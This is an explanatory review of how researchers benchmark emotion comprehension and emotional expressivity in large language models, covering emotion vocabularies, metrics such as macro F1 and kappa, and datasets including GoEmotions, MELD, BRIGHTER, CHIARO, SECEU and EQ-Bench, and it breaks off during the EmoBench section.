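# Benchmarking emotion comprehension and emotional expressivity in large language models

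## What emotion comprehension and emotional expression mean, and how they are scored

Researchers test how well large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, understand and express emotion in text. Emotion comprehension means working out from a text what its writer, or a person in it, feels, how strongly, and why. Emotional expression means producing text in which readers perceive an intended or fitting emotion, and expressivity is the ability to do so. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which keep the tasks and the scoring method fixed so that researchers can compare models.

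Suppose a friend writes "fine, go without me". Many readers would suspect hurt or irritation, though a friend with a bad cold might simply be giving permission. In a comprehension test, the model reads the message, usually with some of the conversation before it, and has to identify what the friend feels. In an expression test, the model writes a reply that suits the friend's mood, or writes the message itself for a character who is resentful and trying to hide it.

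FACET, the benchmark in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), includes a similar message. Mary has caught her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she answers, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. All nine models in the study did worse on hidden feelings like this than on openly stated ones. In English, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 60% on stated feelings and 32% on hidden ones. The 32% is better than it looks, because the model had to pick the exact word or words from a list of 62 emotions.

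### Three ways of describing an emotion

Scoring an answer requires a vocabulary for emotions, and test builders have borrowed theirs from psychology. The simplest vocabulary is a list of names. Paul Ekman proposed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise as basic emotions, while Phillip Shaver and colleagues' list has love in place of disgust. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that no agreed set exists. It uses the 27 emotions plus "neutral" from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments. The length of the list affects the score, because a model that answers "joy" when the correct label is "amusement" is wrong on the GoEmotions list but right on a list of six where joy covers both.

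Another approach places each feeling on two scales instead of naming it. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to activated. The standard map comes from *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980). Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight groups, such as pleasure, excitement and distress, and arrange the groups in a circle with opposites facing each other. From the sorting, he computed an angle for each word, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. The cosine of the angle gives the valence and the sine gives the arousal, both between −1 and 1.

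| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Miserable | 188.7° | −0.99 | −0.15 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Tired | 267.7° | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Two other scaling methods, using other people's judgements, produced nearly the same map. The words don't have sharp boundaries, though. Of the 36 students, 21 put "happy" under pleasure and 8 put it under excitement. Russell suggested that this overlap between neighbouring categories may explain why the words form a circle.

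A near miss can earn partial credit on this map, because sad lies much closer to miserable than to excited. But some very different feelings land in almost the same place. Afraid and angry are close together because both are unpleasant and highly activated, so a friend who is furious at being left out and a friend who is frightened of losing the friendship would get similar coordinates. Researchers have tried adding other scales, such as one from dominant to submissive, but Russell interpreted these as describing the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

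Appraisal theories start from those causes. An appraisal is a person's judgement of what an event means for them, and on this view the pattern of judgements underlies the named emotion. Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, brought the idea into text analysis by labelling about a thousand short descriptions of emotional events. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) lists the questions their annotators answered about each writer:

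- Did the writer want to pay attention to the event?
- Was the writer certain about what was happening?
- Did it take mental or physical effort to deal with?
- Was it pleasant?
- Was the writer responsible for it?
- Could the writer control it?
- Was it beyond anyone's power to change?

These questions distinguish readings of "fine, go without me" that valence and arousal do not distinguish. If the others could have picked another evening and did not bother, anger is a sensible guess. If the friend is ill and nobody can do anything about it, sadness or resignation fits better.

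A four-word message rarely shows how its writer appraised an event. In *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), annotators labelled appraisals more reliably when they knew which emotion the writer had reported, which suggests that the text alone lacked some of the information they needed. In a later dataset, crowd-enVENT, the writers rated the events themselves. According to *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025), it contains 6,600 descriptions of events that contributors recalled from their own lives and rated on 21 appraisal dimensions, each on a five-point scale. It is less clear whether appraisals help a program identify the emotion. Hofmann and colleagues found a benefit only when the input appraisals were of high quality, and their own system predicted emotions no better with appraisals than without them.

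### The four-branch model

These vocabularies describe feelings. For the skills of handling feelings, benchmark builders mostly use the four-branch model of emotional intelligence, which Mayer and Salovey set out in 1997 and Mayer, Caruso and Salovey revised in *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (2016). It treats emotional intelligence as a mental ability, measured by setting problems rather than asking people to rate themselves. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what written tests can measure.

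| Branch | What it covers in people | What text can test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Noticing emotion in faces, voices, language and behaviour; expressing emotion accurately | Naming the feeling in a message; writing with a chosen feeling |
| Using | Letting moods steer attention, memory and judgement | Very little directly, since it presupposes moods |
| Understanding | Knowing causes, mixtures and likely changes of emotion | Nearly all of it |
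| Managing | Keeping up, reducing or strengthening emotions in oneself and others | Advice and replies to other people, but not self-control |

Researchers disagree about what belongs in each branch. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, describes perceiving as non-verbal and therefore tests only understanding, as the branch best suited to models that only handle text. Yet Mayer and colleagues include language among the cues from which people perceive emotion. They also place accurate expression under perceiving, while *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations between people and chatbots, places conveying emotion clearly and appropriately under managing. *AttuneBench* also redefines the "using" branch as taking the human's emotional state into account when solving a problem, which makes the branch testable but shifts it to someone else's emotions. Two benchmarks can therefore both report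 a score for "managing emotion" but measure rather different things.

Another problem is that the four branches may not be separate abilities. When Mayer and colleagues reviewed the results of their own test for humans, they found support for one to three underlying abilities and no strong evidence of a distinct ability to use emotions. They still kept the "using" branch as part of the subject matter. The model is therefore a decent checklist of what a test should cover, but high scores on two branches may come from the same underlying skill.

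### Accuracy, macro F1 and agreement

Suppose the task is to label 100 messages, of which 90 are neutral and 10 are angry. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. A program that answers "neutral" every time gets 90% without identifying any of the angry messages.

Macro F1 reveals this because it scores each emotion separately and takes the plain average, so ten angry messages count as much as ninety neutral ones. For each emotion, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. The F1 score for that emotion is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The always-neutral program has an F1 of 0.95 for neutral and 0 for anger, and a macro F1 of 0.47.

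A second program correctly labels 8 of the 10 angry messages but also labels 12 neutral ones as angry. Its accuracy is lower, at 86%. For anger, its precision is 8/20 and its recall is 8/10, which gives an F1 of 0.53. For neutral, its F1 is 0.92. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.73, well above the first program's. Which program is better depends on the measure, and emotion datasets are often imbalanced in this way.

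"Macro F1" can also refer to a second formula, described in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz checked 42 overview papers for classification competitions, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula. A third variant, weighted F1, counts each emotion in proportion to its frequency. This makes it behave more like accuracy, and the always-neutral program would score 0.85.

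People who label emotions disagree, and researchers need to know how much of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two labellers, removes the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 messages neutral and the other 10 angry, and their labels match on 90 messages, so observed agreement is 0.90. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both had split their labels evenly between neutral and angry, expected agreement would be 0.50, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

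Kappa can also measure agreement between a program and the answer key. The program that always answers "neutral" has observed and expected agreement of 0.90, so its kappa is zero.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same purpose but is more flexible. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with more than two annotators, missing labels, and numerical ratings, where a one-point difference should count less than a four-point difference. For the two annotators above, alpha is about 0.45. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

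These scoring methods don't work directly on a written reply, because there are many good ways to answer "fine, go without me". Lv and colleagues therefore score recognition by accuracy, but compare replies in pairs and combine the verdicts into an Elo rating, a relative score also used in chess.

### Where the reference answer comes from

Each of these numbers compares a model's output with a reference answer, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. The reference answer can come from the benchmark's author, outside annotators or the person whose feelings are in question.

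Paech wrote the reference answers for *EQ-Bench* himself instead of averaging a group's responses, as an earlier test, SECEU, had done. Some weak early models scored at or above the human average on SECEU, and Paech suspected that averaging had compressed the top of the scale, so that a reader more perceptive than the group would lose marks. Writing the answers himself avoids this problem, but it also means that a model's score partly measures how closely its reading of a scene matches his, a limitation he acknowledges.

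Large collections such as GoEmotions usually rely on outside annotators. Taking the majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it only shows how strangers read a text. Li and colleagues compared strangers' readings with the writers' own. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions in their own posts, and then had six annotators and five LLMs label each post. For individual emotions, agreement between the writers and the annotators' majority vote (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45. Measured against the writers' labels, annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached a macro F1 of 0.32, annotators from other groups 0.28, and the models 0.40.

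So the models came closer to the writers than other people did, though nobody came very close. This is awkward for any benchmark with strangers' labels as its key, because a model that read the writer correctly could lose marks for it. (More than half of the posts included images, so the figures are not purely about text.)

The writer's own report is probably the best reference for scoring comprehension, but it doesn't directly measure what the writer felt. Li and colleagues asked people which emotions they believed their post expressed, and some of those posts were up to a year old. The emotion a person means to express can also differ from the one they feel. A friend who writes "fine, go without me" may be seething and want nobody to notice, so "calm" would be the right label for the intended message but not for the friend's anger.

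The gap between expressing an emotion and having one is even wider for text that a model writes. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, instructed models to play characters in particular emotional states, then used a separate program to check which emotion the answers conveyed. They note that an observer sees only behaviour and speech, never the inner state, and that this is true of other people as well. In a test like theirs, the reference answer is the emotion given in the instruction. A model can match it perfectly by writing a resentful line for a resentful character, as a novelist does, so the match is evidence only that the line conveys resentment.

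## Naming the emotion in a text

In the oldest design for testing emotion comprehension, researchers collect texts, choose a list of emotions and have people label each text from the list. They then ask a model to label the same texts and count how many of its labels match the human labels. The design is easy to score and repeat, but researchers' decisions at each step can raise or lower the score.

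### From Reddit comment to score

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions* from Reddit comments posted between 2005 and early 2019, keeping only those with 3 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks as words. A few common emotions would have dominated a plain sample, so they used a rough early model to guess the emotion in each comment and removed some of the comments expressing the most frequent ones. They then picked about 58,000 comments for people to label. Even after this filtering, admiration was 30 times as common as grief.

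GoEmotions uses a list of 27 emotions, chosen to cover what Reddit users express without including near-duplicates. Twelve of them are positive, whereas Ekman's list has only one positive emotion, joy.

Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined in if the first three had chosen no emotion in common. They saw the comment alone, without the thread, the author or the name of the forum. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about. Otherwise they chose neutral, which makes up 26% of all labels. A rater who saw only "fine, go without me" would have little reason to choose anything but neutral. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a later project on emotion classifiers, cites evidence that more of the labels fit a comment when its context is missing.

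The reference answer for a comment is every emotion that at least two raters chose. Demszky and colleagues left out of the test about 4,000 comments that had no such emotion. Excluding them makes the reference answers more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, since those comments are probably the hardest to interpret.

In 2020, testing a model usually meant training it first. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on 80% of the GoEmotions comments and tested it on another 10%. Its macro F1 was 0.46. The score rose to 0.64 when they merged the 27 emotions into Ekman's six, and to 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. The comments were the same each time, so the score depends heavily on the length of the list. By 2025, the best model in *Emo Pillars* had reached 0.55 on the full list, also after training on GoEmotions.

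Chat models don't need this training. *MMAFFBen* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) turned a set of older datasets into prompts, each with a description of the task followed by the text, and gave them to 20 models. This is zero-shot testing, in which the model gets no examples and no training on the dataset. It is closer to how people use chatbots, but it puts the model at a disadvantage against a trained classifier, which has learned from thousands of examples how the dataset's raters distinguish annoyance from anger. A chat model has to guess, so it can be marked wrong even if it understood the comment.

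### Dialogue datasets and the neutral answer

Conversations supply some of the context that single comments lack. In the standard dialogue datasets, each line has one label, and the model can usually see the lines before it.

Two of the datasets come from the sitcom *Friends*. *Emotion Detection on TV Show Transcripts with Sequence-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zahiri and Choi, 2017) introduced the dataset now called EmoryNLP, which labels transcripts with seven emotions. The paper's best program got 37.9% of the labels right, which was promising at the time. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) labelled each of about 13,000 lines with one of Ekman's six emotions or as neutral.

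IEMOCAP is older and comes from a laboratory. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) describes it as about 12 hours of actors performing scripted or improvised dialogues at the University of Southern California. *M2FNet* (2022) lists its usual labels as happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated.

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) contains 13,118 short conversations collected from websites where people practise English. Three experts labelled each line with one of Ekman's six emotions or "other", which *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022) treats as no emotion.

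None of these datasets records people talking about their own lives. *EmoS* (2026) criticises laboratory recordings such as IEMOCAP for lacking ecological validity (resemblance to real situations), and a similar objection applies to sitcom scripts and language exercises. Sitcom writers have to make a character's feelings clear to viewers within seconds, while people texting their friends often don't try to make theirs clear.

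MELD has a further problem as a text benchmark, because its annotators watched the video. One character says, "Great, now he is waving back", with a frown and a flat tone, and the reference answer is disgust. A model that answers "joy" from the words alone is marked wrong, although it could not see the frown or hear the tone. Short lines such as "yeah" and "okay" are also hard to interpret without the voice, and about 42% of the lines in MELD have fewer than five words.

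The proportion of neutral text varies widely across datasets and strongly affects scores. In DailyDialog, 85,572 of about 103,000 lines have no emotion label, so a model that always answers "neutral" is 83.1% accurate. Its precision for neutral is 0.831 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for neutral is 2 × 0.831 × 1 / (0.831 + 1), or 0.91. Its F1 for each of the six emotions is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.91/7, or 0.13.

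| Dataset | Labels | Share neutral (= accuracy of always answering "neutral") | Macro F1 of always answering "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 7 | 83% | 0.13 |
| MELD (test lines) | 7 | 48% | 0.09 |
| IEMOCAP | 6 | 23% | 0.06 |

Happiness makes up 74% of the emotional lines in DailyDialog, which is a second reason accuracy can mislead. A model that recognised every happy line and labelled everything else neutral would have an accuracy of 95.6% but a macro F1 of only 0.28, because it would miss all of the roughly 4,500 lines that express anger, disgust, fear, sadness or surprise.

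Real systems have behaved a little like this. The best text-only system that Poria and colleagues tested on MELD in 2018 had a weighted F1 of 0.57. Its F1 was 0.76 for neutral, 0.09 for fear and 0.02 for disgust, and its unweighted average over the seven labels was 0.36.

### BRIGHTER and the gap between languages

Most of the early datasets are in English or a few other widely used languages. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, many of which are from Africa and Asia, and recruited fluent speakers to label them. The annotators chose all of Ekman's six emotions that applied to a text and rated the strength of each from 0 to 3. Their task was to judge "perceived" emotion, meaning what most people would think the speaker might have felt.

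An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average strength is above 0.5. Suppose two of five annotators detect slight anger in a text and rate it 1, while the other three rate it 0. The average is 0.4, so anger doesn't count. If one of the two had rated it 2, the average would be 0.6 and anger would be part of the reference answer. One annotator's choice between slight and moderate anger can therefore decide whether a model's answer is marked correct.

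The tests used five open models, the newest from early 2025, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The best macro F1 was 0.80 in Hindi, 0.66 in English, 0.27 in Yoruba and 0.20 in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The texts differ as well as the languages, so these scores don't simply rank how well the models know each language. The Hindi annotators made up emotional sentences for the dataset, and about 80% of the Hindi test sentences have a single label. The Yoruba texts come from the news. The English set doesn't include disgust, so its average covers fewer emotions.

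The Emakhuwa texts allow a cleaner comparison because they are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones. Qwen2.5-72B, the best model on average, scored 0.40 on the Portuguese texts and 0.20 on the Emakhuwa translations. The content was essentially the same, so most of that drop must come from the language.

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition with more than 700 participants, which used the BRIGHTER data and added four languages. The best macro F1 was 0.82 for English, 0.55 for Mozambican Portuguese and 0.33 for Emakhuwa. These systems had advantages that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. The team that came first in 20 of 28 languages combined the answers of five models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and had trained two of the five on the competition data.

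In another track, teams could not use any training data in the language under test. The best English score barely changed, at 0.80, but the best Emakhuwa score dropped to 0.21. The scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025 and are probably out of date. The gap between languages may last longer, since it depends on how much text exists in each language for a model to learn from.

### Why plainly signalled feelings make easy tests

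The Hindi result may reflect a more general problem. People who have to write an emotional sentence tend to make the emotion obvious, so naming it doesn't require much comprehension.

In GoEmotions, for example, the comment "OMG, yep!!! That is the final answer. Thank you so much!" is labeled gratitude and approval. A program could identify the gratitude by searching for the word "thank". When Demszky and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common under each label, they found "thanks" for gratitude, "lol" for amusement and "love" for love. BERT also scored highest on these three emotions, with F1 scores of 0.86, 0.80 and 0.78. Grief had only two such words, "died" and "rip", and BERT's F1 score for it was 0.

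Grief is also the rarest label, so BERT had few examples to learn from. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because BERT reached 0.60 on fear, which is fairly rare too. Words such as "scared" and "afraid" probably helped. The human raters, who needed no training examples, also agreed most about gratitude, admiration and amusement, and least about grief and nervousness.

Recognising a stated feeling is still part of comprehension, and a chatbot needs to be able to do it. But a benchmark full of texts that state the feeling can't distinguish a model that understands the situation from one that only matches words to labels. The lower scores on hidden feelings in FACET suggest that a harder test has to remove the emotional words and leave only the situation.

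### CHIARO: two people, one event, opposite feelings

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) introduces CHIARO, a test made up of 1,000 one-sentence scenes in which the same event leaves one person with a positive emotion and another with a negative one. In one scene, a door wedge catches with a thump. The daughter in the bedroom knows the door will now stay shut and feels relief, while her mother in the hallway thinks someone is forcing the door and feels fear.

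The design follows appraisal theory by having two people judge the same event against different goals or with different knowledge. Bommana and colleagues chose ten emotions and gave each a trigger, a feature the scene must contain. For example, relief requires an earlier threat that has gone away, and gratitude requires an identifiable helper.

The story ideas came from a Reddit forum where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, turned these into scenes for a chosen pair of emotions. A filter rejected any sentence with one of 71 banned words or phrases, including "happy", "smiles" and "slumped shoulders". Two people then labelled the scenes independently and discussed their disagreements until they had one reference answer for each person in each scene.

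In CHIARO, a model gets a sentence and five options for each person. The options are all positive for one person and all negative for the other, so they reveal who feels good and who feels bad, although Bommana and colleagues present CHIARO as a test of whether models can work that out. The model only has to pick the right kind of good or bad feeling, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

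Even so, no model did very well. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 had the highest macro F1, at 67.3, and six of the seven models scored between 64 and 67.3. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, at 59.9. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, scored only one point below GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so more than a year of general progress did little to raise scores.

The table shows GPT-5.5's error counts, calculated from its published precision and recall. Each half of the table covers 1,000 answers, one per scene.

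| Emotion | What the scene has to contain | Reference answer | GPT-5.5 chose it | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Something good has already happened | 201 | 54 | 40 |
| Gratitude | An identifiable person helped | 225 | 86 | 82 |
| Relief | An earlier threat or worry has gone | 221 | 502 | 212 |
| Pride | Success through the person's own effort | 166 | 203 | 137 |
| Excitement | Something good is about to happen | 187 | 155 | 126 |
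| Anger | Someone treated the person unfairly | 253 | 267 | 181 |
| Sadness | A loss with nobody to blame | 174 | 145 | 111 |
| Disgust | Someone did something morally revolting | 164 | 114 | 101 |
| Embarrassment | Exposure or failure in front of others | 210 | 281 | 200 |
| Fear | A bad outcome that may still happen | 199 | 193 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 answered "relief" for half of the people with a positive emotion, more than twice as often as it should have. When it missed joy or gratitude, it usually answered "relief" instead. The other models also overused "relief", and more than half of the "relief" answers from each of the seven models were wrong. Among the negative emotions, GPT-5.5 overused "embarrassment", but by much less.

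Joy can be hard to identify because the same event may also suggest other emotions. In one scene, a committee posts its results, and Mina learns that it has accepted her application while Evan learns that it has rejected his. Mina's good news suggests joy, but she presumably worked on the application, which suggests pride, and she might also feel relief after waiting for the decision. The human annotators also found joy the hardest emotion to agree on, though they still agreed with each other about it far more often than GPT-5.5 agreed with them.

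The kind of event made a smaller difference. In "physical" scenes, the trigger is contact, force or a change to an object, such as someone taking the last item from a shelf. In "non-physical" scenes, it is something like an announcement or an overheard remark. GPT-5.5 scored 64.9 on physical scenes and 70.0 on non-physical ones, and only Qwen3.5-9B did better on the physical ones. The annotators agreed slightly less about physical scenes (kappa of 0.81 against 0.85), so those scenes may be more ambiguous.

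### How far the models are below people

Bommana and colleagues report a human score of 93.0, about 26 points above GPT-5.5. The two scores aren't really comparable, because the human score comes from marking the two annotators against reference answers they had decided on themselves.

Before any discussion, the two annotators chose the same emotion for about 86% of the people in the scenes. Their shared choice became the reference answer, so both were automatically right in those cases. They settled the remaining 14% by discussion. If they usually settled on one of their two original choices, one annotator was right and the other wrong, which added about 7 points to their average score. That brings it to 93%, almost exactly the reported figure. Any two annotators who agreed this often would have scored about 93%, however well or badly they understood the scenes.

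A fairer comparison uses the annotators' agreement with each other before the discussion, which was 83.9% for positive emotions and 88.5% for negative ones. GPT-5.5 matched the reference answers 59.7% of the time for positive emotions and 76.8% for negative ones. The gap averages 18 points and is about twice as large for positive emotions. A third person might match the reference answers a little more often than the annotators agreed with each other, so 18 points is probably a slight underestimate, but 26 is too high.

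Some of the remaining gap may come from CHIARO's rules about its labels. The prompt left out the rules that relief requires an earlier threat and that joy is for good things that have already happened. When Bommana and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a tiny model by current standards, on 800 of the scenes, its accuracy on 100 new ones was 69.5%. GPT-5.5 scored about 68% on the whole set without training on any of the scenes. RoBERTa-large had probably learned how these two annotators use the word "relief", since it seems unlikely that it understands people as well as GPT-5.5 does.

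But the training has to be the right kind. ModernBERT-large, a classifier trained on GoEmotions, scored 79.6 on Reddit comments with the same ten emotions but only 29.0 on CHIARO. Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to work out which person has which feeling. But they scored the classifier by taking its top positive emotion for one person and its top negative emotion for the other, so it never had to decide who felt what. Some of the drop is probably due to the switch from Reddit comments to described scenes, and much of the rest is probably due to the absence of words like "thanks" and "scared".

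## Rating feelings in short scenes and taking human emotional intelligence tests

CHIARO has one correct emotion for each person in a scene, so a model that answers "relief" for someone who is mostly joyful and slightly relieved gets no credit. Other tests allow for mixed feelings by having the model rate several emotions at once. Researchers have also given models some of psychologists' multiple-choice tests of emotional intelligence, which were written for people.

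### SECEU: sharing ten points among four emotions

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced SECEU (Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding), a test made up of 40 very short stories. In one, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off, and its builder finds a part she could improve. The test-taker divides ten points among four emotions to show how strongly the builder would feel each one.

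The reference answer is the average response of 541 students in China. For the aeroplane story, it is 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. An answer's score is its distance from these numbers: take the difference for each emotion, square the four differences, add them up and take the square root. Lower is better. The average distance over the 40 stories then becomes an "EQ" on the same scale as IQ, where the average student scores 100:

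EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − distance) / 0.822

Here 2.79 is the students' average distance and 0.822 is the standard deviation. GPT-4's distance was 1.89, which gave it an EQ of about 117, higher than 89% of the students. All but one of the other models that could complete the test scored between 85 and 115. Wang and colleagues tried several prompts on many of the models and kept the best result, which gave those models some advantage.

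Averaging hundreds of answers smooths out strong opinions, so this scoring method rewards hedging. A test-taker who ignores the aeroplane story and gives every emotion 2.5 points gets a distance of √(1.06² + 0.59² + 0.72² + 0.93²), or 1.69, which is much better than the average student's and better than GPT-4's average. Another who reads the story as the students did but answers more decisively, with 5, 4, 1 and 0, puts the emotions in exactly the right order but gets a worse distance of 2.44.

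The same is true of another published example, about a woman whose tumour is probably incurable, where four equal ratings have a distance of only 1.12. These are two of the 40 stories, and the others may be less flat. But hedging could explain why Babbage, a small early OpenAI model that needed special prompts to finish the test, got an EQ of 100.

Paech identified four faults in SECEU before building his own test:

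- Using the crowd's average as the reference answer squeezes the top of the scale.
- The stories may be too simple to separate good readers from very good ones.
- The four ratings have to add up to ten. Weak models struggle with the arithmetic, and because a model writes its ratings one after another, the early ones limit what is left for the later ones.
- All four emotions are plausible, so it is often unclear which should get more points. The options for the woman with the tumour are desperate, fear, helpless and sad.

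### The first EQ-Bench

The first version of EQ-Bench, from December 2023, has 60 questions, each about a short dialogue. Paech prompted GPT-4 to write the dialogues as scenes of conflict or tension, because its other scenes had little emotional nuance and ended predictably. In one dialogue, Brandon, a critic, tells Cecilia that anyone who can't handle criticism is in the wrong industry, and she accuses him of dissecting art like a corpse. The model being tested rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels.

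Paech set the reference answers himself. He also changed the choice of emotions so that a typical question has some that are obviously wrong, some that are obviously right and some that require careful reading to judge.

The table follows his worked example. The model's ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 add up to 20, so the scoring program halves them to bring the total to 10, then compares them with the reference answer. The last column shows a model that gives all four emotions the same rating, which always becomes 2.5 each.

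| Emotion | Model's rating | Rating after scaling | Reference answer | Difference | Difference for equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Confident | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dismissive | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

The score is 10 minus the total difference, so the model gets 6 out of 10 and the hedging model gets 2. Hedging scores much worse here than in SECEU because the reference ratings vary widely between emotions. The overall result is the average over all questions, expressed out of 100. Paech chose the formula so that random answers would score about 0.

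Because of the scaling, ratings of 6, 0, 7, 7 get the same score as ratings of 3, 0, 3.5, 3.5, so the test measures the mixture of emotions but not their strength. Paech did this deliberately, since there is no agreed standard for how angry a "7" is. In version 2, he expanded the test to 171 questions and compared the ratings on their original scale from 0 to 10, so strength counts again. Small differences from the reference answer lower the score relatively little.

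In the first version, each model also criticised its own answers and revised them, and its final score was the higher of its averages before and after revision. Revising raised scores by 9% on average, though some models' scores fell. GPT-4 came first with 62.5, ahead of Claude 2 with 52.1 and GPT-3.5 with 49.2, while OpenAI's old Curie model scored 9.3. No group of people took the test, so it is hard to say whether 62.5 is good. Paech doesn't consider a score of 100 realistic, since careful readers can disagree about a scene.

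SECEU and EQ-Bench look almost identical to a test-taker, but they rank models very differently. Oasst, an open model from 2023, had an EQ of 107 on SECEU, slightly above GPT-3.5's 103, but on EQ-Bench it scored 7.7 to GPT-3.5's 49.5. At least one of the tests must be a poor measure of emotional understanding, and it is more likely to be SECEU because its reference answers are flat.

### Emotional understanding or general ability?

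EQ-Bench scores correlated much more strongly with scores on MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 questions on a wide range of academic subjects. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Paech argues that working out what Brandon feels takes the same kind of understanding and reasoning as answering other hard questions, so a short test of emotional understanding can stand in for a long test of broad ability. He had said in advance that a good benchmark should agree with established ones.

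EQ-Bench scores agreed almost perfectly with scores on MMLU, an academic exam, which is a reason for caution if the goal is to measure emotional understanding in particular. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the standard ways of checking that a psychological test measures what it should. Two of them are convergent validity, meaning that the test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't simply duplicate tests of something else. EQ-Bench agreed only weakly with SECEU, probably because of problems with SECEU, but its strong agreement with MMLU makes it unclear whether EQ-Bench measures anything that MMLU doesn't.

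The 0.97 correlation is high partly because the 16 models varied so widely in ability, with MMLU scores from 27 to 86. A model from 2023 that could barely follow a dialogue would fail both tests. Among the seven models that scored between 60 and 71 on MMLU, the correlation (calculated from Paech's published scores) is only 0.56. For example, Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 3.5 scored 63 and 64 on MMLU, but 52 and 37 on EQ-Bench.

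Seven models are too few to support firm conclusions, and inflated MMLU scores could explain the remaining differences. Some small models may have scored too high on MMLU because their training prepared them for that style of question, which is how Paech explains a similar mismatch. MMLU has also leaked into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models had probably seen 13.8% of its questions in training, and that superficial changes to the questions lowered accuracy by 7 points on average.

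More recent evidence suggests that a model's emotional skill can improve without its general ability improving. *EIBench* (2026) reports training two open models to handle emotional conversations better. The models improved at that but barely changed on tests of science, coding and following instructions, and got slightly worse at competition mathematics. This is a more direct test than a correlation because it changes one skill and checks whether the others change too. But holding a conversation is a different task from rating Brandon's feelings, and a model could learn a better conversational manner without getting better at understanding people.

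In the FACET results from Lv and colleagues, model rankings vary by task even on questions with fixed answers. GPT-5 was the best of nine models at predicting emotions in English, with 55%, but came eighth at judging what is socially appropriate, with 57% against 69% for Kimi K2. In *AttuneBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly came first at predicting which replies people preferred but last on one of the yes-or-no tasks. If these tests measured only general ability, a strong model should rank near the top of all of them, apart from some noise.

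### EmoBench: feelings, causes and what to do

For *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted questions that a model couldn't answer by matching familiar patterns, such as "lost something" with "sad". They first had GPT-4 draft some scenarios, but it kept stating the emotions and their causes outright, so they used the drafts for ideas and wrote the 400 questions by hand, in English and Chinese.

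Half of the questions test understanding. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "Full", and a student gets an F on a hard test. The correct answer is pride, but the models tended to choose disappointment. In another, Susan is crying because she has finally got a job offer, and her mother walks in and hugs her. The models answered that the mother was delighted about the job, although nobody had told her.

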